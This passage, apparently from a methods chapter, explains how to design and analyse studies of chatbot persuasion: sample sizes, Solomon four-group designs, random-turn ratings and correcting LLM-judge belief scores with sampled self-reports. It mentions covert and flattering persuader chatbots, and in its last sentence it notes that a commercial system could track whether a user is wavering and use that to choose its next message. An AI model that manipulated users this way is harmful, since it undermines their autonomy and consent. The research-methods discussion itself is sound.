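In the simplest design, everyone talks to the same chatbot and rates the proposition at the end, but a randomly chosen half also rate it after every message. If the average final rating is 56 in that half and 60 in the other, the estimated effect of asking for interim ratings is −4 points.

Small effects take a lot of people to detect. Suppose final ratings have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 20 points, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level if the true difference $\delta$ is 3 points. The number of people needed in each group is

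$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 20^2}{3^2} \approx 700.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Moore and colleagues sorted the trajectories of 84 people into two clusters. A study with that many people in each group could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more. Detecting a disturbance of 0.06 standard deviations, the average that Miles and colleagues found in health trials, would take more than six times as many people as detecting a 3-point difference.

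Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average. If the chatbot argues for the closure with some people and against it with others, interim questions that make everyone harder to persuade will lower the ratings of the first group and raise those of the second. The researcher should therefore compare asked and unasked people separately for each side. Even then, the questions might raise the ratings of half of a group by 5 points and lower those of the other half by 5. The average wouldn't change, and the standard deviation would grow only from 20 to 20.6, which is too little to notice.

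The two groups may give different final ratings even if their beliefs are the same, since people who have already given four ratings may try to stay consistent with them. Giving both groups a secret ballot or a new question at the end would help distinguish a change in belief from a change in reporting. Dropout can also bias the comparison, because if people who dislike the chatbot also tire of the slider and leave, those who remain will look more persuaded than the unasked group. Collecting a final rating from everyone, including people who stopped early, would reduce this bias.

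Because both groups write replies, this design can also show whether giving ratings changes what people write.

### The Solomon four-group design

A rating taken before the conversation can also disturb beliefs, and giving it to everyone doesn't solve the problem if it makes people harder to persuade. McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne (2014), in *In randomization we trust?*, point out that trials normally assume the effects of assessment and treatment simply add up.

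*Pretest sensitisation* is a change in the effect of a treatment that is caused by measuring people beforehand. The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a way to detect it in 1949. Researchers randomly decide who receives the treatment and, separately, who answers the first question, which makes four groups. Everyone answers the final question. Here are some invented average final ratings:

| | Rated beforehand | Not rated beforehand |
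|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argues for the closure | 56 | 60 |
| Chatbot discusses something else | 50 | 51 |
| Effect of the persuasion | 6 | 9 |

The first question lowered the final rating by 1 point among people who weren't persuaded and by 4 points among those who were. This 3-point difference is the *interaction*, and because of it, a study in which everyone gave a first rating would report an effect of 6 points instead of 9.

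In a chatbot study, this design requires a change to the rule used in PersuasionTrace, where the first rating determines which side the persuader argues. Some participants give no first rating, so the researcher has to assign the persuader's side at random. Some people will then hear arguments for what they already believe, but random error in the first rating can no longer be mistaken for persuasion.

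McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues (2011), in *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?*, reviewed ten Solomon studies of behaviour outside the laboratory. Two of them show that the interaction can go in either direction. One tested home visits that encouraged Cherokee women to have cervical screening, and the other tested training for Norwegian students who would teach their peers about sex. The table gives the share who attended screening or used a condom.

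| Study | First assessment? | With the programme | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Yes | 71% | 65% | +6 |
| Screening | No | 76% | 63% | +13 |
| Condom use | Yes | 70% | 51% | +19 |
| Condom use | No | 43% | 52% | −9 |

The home visits seemed to work better without a first interview, but chance could easily explain the difference. The training seemed to work only for students who had first filled in an 80-item questionnaire, perhaps because answering it had made them think. That result depends heavily on one group of 49 students, and was weaker and no longer significant after a year. The review concluded that there were too few good studies to say whether such biases exist.

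One reason for the weak evidence is that interactions are hard to detect. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so it contains the random variation of four averages instead of two. To detect an interaction of 3 points under the same conditions as before, a study needs

$$n = \frac{4\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 20^2}{3^2} \approx 1{,}400$$

people in each of the four groups, or 5,600 altogether. The simple comparison needed 1,400 altogether. Crossing both the first question and the interim questions with the treatment would make eight groups.

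A non-significant interaction is therefore poor evidence that asking is harmless. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) examines a similar mistake in experiments where each person receives two treatments in turn. Researchers often test whether the first treatment affects responses to the second, and combine the data from both if they find nothing significant. Liu and Zhang took a real experiment of this kind, with answers on a three-point scale, and subtracted 0.20 points from one group's second answers to create such an effect. The test result was still not significant. They show that this test generally has less power than the test of the treatment itself, and that choosing the analysis based on its result typically produces confidence intervals that are too narrow.

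A researcher can calculate how large the disturbance would have to be to overturn a study's conclusion. Suppose that, among people who give interim ratings, one chatbot shifts beliefs by 10 points and another by 7. The first is still more persuasive in ordinary conversations unless the ratings reduced the second chatbot's effect by at least 3 points more than they reduced the first's. The researcher can then consider whether a difference that large is plausible.

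### What a first rating costs and gains

Survey researchers have tested the effect of a first rating on a much larger scale. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) compared measuring once with measuring twice in six studies. The two designs tended to give the same results, and measuring twice made the estimates considerably more precise. The authors encouraged other researchers to measure twice.

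Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six experiments with each of three samples, 13,163 Americans in total. In three, each person received one version of the information and some also answered the question beforehand, making these in effect Solomon designs. In one of these, people learned that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the federal budget. In the sample from Prolific, an online recruitment service, this raised support for foreign aid by 11.1 points out of 100 among people who answered only afterwards and by 6.8 points among those who had also answered beforehand.

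The effect was smaller with two measurements in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and 20% smaller on average (interval 11.5% to 28.5%). The earlier study was probably too small to detect this difference. If the same reduction occurred in conversations with a chatbot, a measured effect of 9 points would correspond to about 11 points among people who had given no first rating. But the treatments in these experiments were at most a few sentences long, and nobody argued back.

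Jordan and colleagues still recommend measuring twice in most studies, because it roughly halved the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. The first rating shows where each person started, which lets researchers account for much of the variation between people. If the true effect is 9 points and a first rating reduces it by 20%, the bias is 1.8 points. The overall error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error.

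| Standard error without a first rating | Standard error with one | Overall error without | Overall error with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Asking for a first rating makes the estimate more precise but can also bias it. The added precision is worth the bias in a small study but not in a very large one, because more participants reduce the standard error but not the bias. A compromise is to skip the first rating and adjust for something else that predicts the final rating, such as a person's party or an answer from a survey weeks earlier.

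None of this shows that interim ratings have equally mild effects. *Unfreezing attitudes*, a proposal for an extended Solomon experiment, suggests why timing might matter. In its model, a question draws a person's attention to an attitude, and the attitude then takes more information to change. A rating before the persuasion would therefore weaken the persuasion's effect, while a rating afterwards might preserve it. An interim rating comes after some messages and before others, so it could do both.

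### Asking once, at a random turn

To estimate how belief changes during a conversation, and not just the size of the disturbance, a researcher can have a computer pick one of the four messages at random before each conversation and ask the participant for a single interim rating after that message. No earlier interim question can have affected the answer, so the average rating after message 2 estimates what the whole group would have said at that point in a conversation without interim questions. Together, the four averages estimate how the group's belief would change without the disturbance. Yearsley and Pothos used the same idea when they fitted their model of the murder study using only each group's first verdict on the evidence.

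A first rating can also affect the measured path of belief. To avoid this, the people who give interim ratings must not have rated the proposition before the conversation. A separate group, also chosen at random, can supply the starting average.

Comparing this path with that of people who answer after every message shows how the disturbance builds up. In this invented example, the questions hold beliefs back:

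| Average rating after message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People answering for the first time | 50 | 54 | 57 | 60 |
| People answering after every message | 50 | 52 | 53 | 54 |
| Difference | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 |

The −4 after message 3 is the effect of having answered after messages 1 and 2. After message 1, everyone is answering for the first time, so the two averages should match apart from chance. If they don't, the instructions may be the cause. People who expect a question after every message may read more critically from the start, as PersuasionTrace's participants may have done, so everyone should receive the same instructions, for instance that a question may appear at some point.

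The design can't show how any one person's belief changed, because each person is measured only once. If half the group is at 40 and half at 60 after message 2, and the same is true after message 3, perhaps nobody moved, or perhaps everyone switched between 40 and 60. A researcher could see that average belief rose after the chatbot's invented survey, but couldn't tell whether Mina's belief changed.

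It also requires conversations to last, because people who leave after message 2 can't answer after message 4. If they leave because they are unconvinced, the later averages will be too high. Even a person's first answer can create the opinion it records, as Owen's might.

Asking each person only once makes the estimates much less precise. With 1,400 people divided among four messages, each average comes from 350 people and has a margin of error of about 2 points. A change between one message and the next has to be about 4 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Asking the same people twice would reveal smaller changes, but it would bring back the disturbance.

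### Varying the number of questions

In another design, researchers give groups different numbers of interim questions and check for a trend in the final ratings. Suppose groups who answer 0, 1, 2 and 4 questions give final ratings of 60, 58, 56 and 52. Each question seems to lower the final rating by 2 points. Even without the first group, a straight line through the other three would give an estimate of 60 for people asked no questions.

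This works only if every question has the same effect. Suppose only the first question changes people's belief, so that the groups finish at 60, 54, 54 and 54. Without the group that was asked no questions, the researcher would see no trend and wrongly conclude that the questions are harmless. The effect can also change direction. In Yearsley and Pothos's repeat experiment, giving one extra verdict made people less likely to stay with "innocent", but giving several made them more likely to. A study of this kind should always include a group that answers no interim questions.

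Including intermediate groups requires many more people. If the trend is a straight line and four questions shift the final rating by 3 points, a study with only the groups asked 0 and 4 questions needs 1,400 people. Spreading people equally over groups asked 0, 1, 2 and 4 questions raises the total to about 2,550, but lets the researcher check whether the trend is a straight line. The researcher also has to randomise when the questions appear, because otherwise a group with two questions might differ from a group with one only because its last question came later.

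### Scoring every conversation and asking a few people

A researcher can score the text of every conversation for the user's belief, ask a random subset of users to rate their own belief, and use those ratings to correct the average text score.

Suppose a language-model judge scores 2,000 conversations and the average inferred stance is 58. The researcher asks 300 of the users, chosen at random, and their answers are on average 4 points lower than the scores for the same people. The corrected average is 58 − 4 = 54. In symbols, it is

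$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in A} (r_j - f_j),$$

where $f_i$ is the score for conversation $i$, $N$ is the number of conversations, $A$ is the set of $n$ people who were asked, and $r_j$ is person $j$'s answer.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops this kind of correction for predictions from any machine-learning system, and traces the version for averages to an older survey-sampling method. The paper's basic version keeps the labelled and unlabelled cases separate. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduces *design-based supervised learning*, which scores all the documents together, as in the example.

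It may seem simpler to average the 300 answers and ignore the text. But those 300 people might happen to be more favourable than the rest. If their average score is 60, their average answer is 56, and the scores for all 2,000 conversations reveal that 56 is probably too high. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points and the gaps between answers and scores have one of 12, the corrected average has a margin of error of

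$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{20^2}{2000} + 12^2\left(\frac{1}{300} - \frac{1}{2000}\right)} \approx 1.5 \text{ points.}$$

The 300 answers alone would have a margin of 2.3 points. The researcher would need answers from about 660 people to match the precision of the corrected average without using any text.

A poor judge can make the estimate less precise. If the gaps had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin would be 2.8. To correct for this, every score in the formula can be multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. The estimate is 54 with a weight of 1, which leaves the formula unchanged, 55 with a weight of one half, and 56 with a weight of 0, which removes the text from the calculation. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation? (2026)* notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the scores are biased, and *PPI++ (2023)* gives a method for choosing the weight from the data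 so that useless scores have little effect.

### Rules for a valid correction

When the researcher asks someone for a rating, the judge's score for that person may use only text written before the question. The method of Angelopoulos and colleagues assumes that conversations with and without ratings come from the same population, which is no longer true once giving a rating affects what someone writes. Suppose people's replies match their ratings more closely after they give them, and the judge reads those replies, so the average gap between its scores and the ratings falls from 4 points to 2. The corrected average is then about 56 instead of 54, because most of the 2,000 users never gave a rating and their scores are still 4 points too high.

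The researcher should also calculate the correction separately for each experimental group. Suppose users of a flattering chatbot write polite agreement, and their text scores average 60, which is 8 points higher than their answers. Users of a blunter chatbot have text scores that average 56 and match their answers. The text scores alone suggest that the flattering chatbot left people more favourable, but the corrected averages are 52 for the flattering chatbot and 56 for the blunter one. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues with labels that were 90% accurate, uncorrected errors meant that 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

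The researcher mustn't train the judge on the same answers used to correct it, because it would fit them unusually well and the gaps would look too small. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference (2026)* makes the same point about predictions in general. If the researcher has no other answers to train on, they can divide the 300 people into ten groups of 30 and, for each group, train a model on the other 270 answers and use it to score the 30 left out. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, found that a method of this kind gives more precise results than setting aside part of the answers for training only.

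Random selection is essential, but not everyone needs the same chance of being asked. A researcher might ask 30% of users whose replies are hard to interpret and 10% of the others. Egami and colleagues' method then gives each user the value

$$f_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(r_i - f_i),$$

where $R_i$ is 1 for people the researcher asks and 0 for everyone else, and $\pi_i$ is the person's chance of being asked. Averaging these values gives the corrected result. They mean little individually. Someone with a 15% chance of being asked, a score of 70 and an answer of 64 gets 70 − 6/0.15 = 30, which is nowhere near either number. The method also can't repair refusals. If 60 of the 300 people skip the question because the chatbot annoyed them, the remaining answers will be too favourable.

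The researcher can correct a whole trajectory by combining this method with a question at a random turn. Suppose a separate group of 300 of the 2,000 people answers after each of the four messages. By message 4, 900 people have already answered, so their later replies no longer count as undisturbed. The other 1,100 conversations can still be scored at that point, and they represent the whole group because the 900 were chosen at random.

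The corrected average estimates what people would have answered if asked, which may not be what they believe. If everyone adds 5 points to their answer to please the researcher, the corrected average will be 5 points too high.

### Cheaper precautions

Some researchers lack both the participants and the budget for these designs. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* (French, Miles and colleagues, 2021) offers guidance for health trials that also helps in smaller studies. The project, MERIT, combined evidence reviews with an expert workshop and produced 14 recommendations. Its warning signs include repeated measurement, a short follow-up, self-reported outcomes and outcomes with strong social norms. A chatbot study with interim ratings has at least the first three.

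French and colleagues reserve the Solomon design for trials with several such signs. A less demanding option is a small experiment inside a larger study. If ten research teams each assigned 70 people to give interim ratings and 70 to skip them, no team could detect a 3-point disturbance alone, but together they would have 700 people in each condition. The pooled result would be an average, so it could still be wrong for a particular topic or chatbot.

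They also suggest asking only some participants about the process by which a treatment works, and using the same measurements in every group. If only the people who talk to the persuader give interim ratings, any effect of the ratings is counted as an effect of persuasion. But using the same measurements in every group can hide part of a treatment's effect if the measurements resemble the treatment. Suppose a study tests whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it asks users to rate their agreement during the conversation. If both groups also rate their agreement on a slider, the comparison group gets much of the same treatment, and the tactic looks less effective than it is.

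Researchers can also hide the ratings from the persuader and tell users that they are hidden, though this doesn't reduce the effect of answering on the user. It is also sensible not to ask users for their reasons, since writing them down may strengthen a view. Neither precaution makes a study harder to run.

Filler questions, meant to make people forget their first rating before they give a second, seem less useful. Jordan and colleagues found that putting more survey content between the two questions didn't reduce the disturbance. If anything, the treatment effect shrank slightly more, by about 1.4% of its average size for each extra item. Much of this content came from other experiments with repeated questions, so neutral filler might work better, but it would still interrupt a chat.

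Changing the question has slightly better support. *The reactive effect of pretesting in attitude change research (1980)* reports an experiment with 203 students in which a favourable first questionnaire kept negative feelings about a treatment from developing. The effect was small and appeared only when the first and last questionnaires were identical. A researcher could therefore ask Ruth once about the Saturday closure, then whether shops do better without cars, then whether she would sign a petition for the plan. But people may find some statements easier to accept than others. If the first statement averages 5 points more than the second among the same people, asking them in that order creates an apparent fall of 5 points. Randomising the order removes this effect from the group average, but not from the changes measured in Ruth. Questions about related claims may also make people think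 harder about the subject.

### When the question gives away the topic

Researchers can ask users fewer questions about their beliefs when the persuasion is covert. In the eight-week experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, a weekly rating of the policy could have shown users what the chatbot was trying to influence. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, describe how warning people that an appeal will challenge their existing views is likely to make them resist it. A user who has just rated an economic policy might notice the chatbot's next remark about it and become suspicious.

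Asking each person in only one randomly chosen week would avoid this disturbance for everyone who hasn't answered yet. The researcher could hide the question among others on unrelated subjects and send it as a separate survey. But if about 1,050 people used the covert chatbot and as many used the ordinary one, each week's comparison would include only about 130 people from each group. Its standard error would be 0.12 standard deviations, more than three times the total effect the researchers found. The design could detect a large temporary shift in the third week, but not a small one.

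Researchers can score users' messages without asking about their beliefs, but users may not mention the policy for weeks. Those who do are probably more interested in it than the others, so estimating everyone's beliefs from their messages requires a correction based on a random sample of users.

### Consent to silent inference

When a judge infers people's beliefs without their knowledge, they can't decline, as they could with a question, or correct a wrong inference. If Ruth says "fair point" to be polite, the judge might record her as supporting a plan she opposes. The judge may also infer something she never meant to reveal, such as her politics or religion, which European data-protection law treats as especially sensitive.

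Telling people about the inference can cause some of the reactivity that the researcher was trying to avoid. A user who knows that a model is scoring every message for their view of the closure may write more carefully, or may start thinking about a view they would otherwise have ignored.

French and colleagues discuss a similar conflict in health research. People who could see their step count walked more, but people wearing a sealed step counter that researchers had described as a "posture monitor" did not. The guidance allows researchers to withhold information when full disclosure would compromise an essential part of the study. The study must have strong scientific merit and a plan for managing harm, and the researchers must justify withholding the information in the protocol and their ethics application. They should withhold as little as possible and disclose it as soon as they can.

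In PersuasionTrace, Moore and colleagues delayed a different disclosure, telling participants only afterwards that they had been talking to a language model. Participants had given informed consent and could stop at any time.

For silent inference, participants could agree at the start that researchers will analyse their messages for opinions, without learning which opinions. Afterwards, the researchers would name the proposition and let people withdraw their transcripts. Withdrawals might bias the results if people who changed their minds were more likely to withdraw, but giving people a real choice means accepting that risk. The researchers can also delete each person's scores once they have calculated the group averages, since the correction formula was never meant to estimate any one person's belief.

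Users of a commercial chatbot have usually not agreed to take part in a persuasion study, and a general clause in the terms of service is much weaker than the consent study participants would give. The company also has a use for the scores that a researcher doesn't, because a system that estimates after each message whether a user is wavering can use that estimate to choose its next message.
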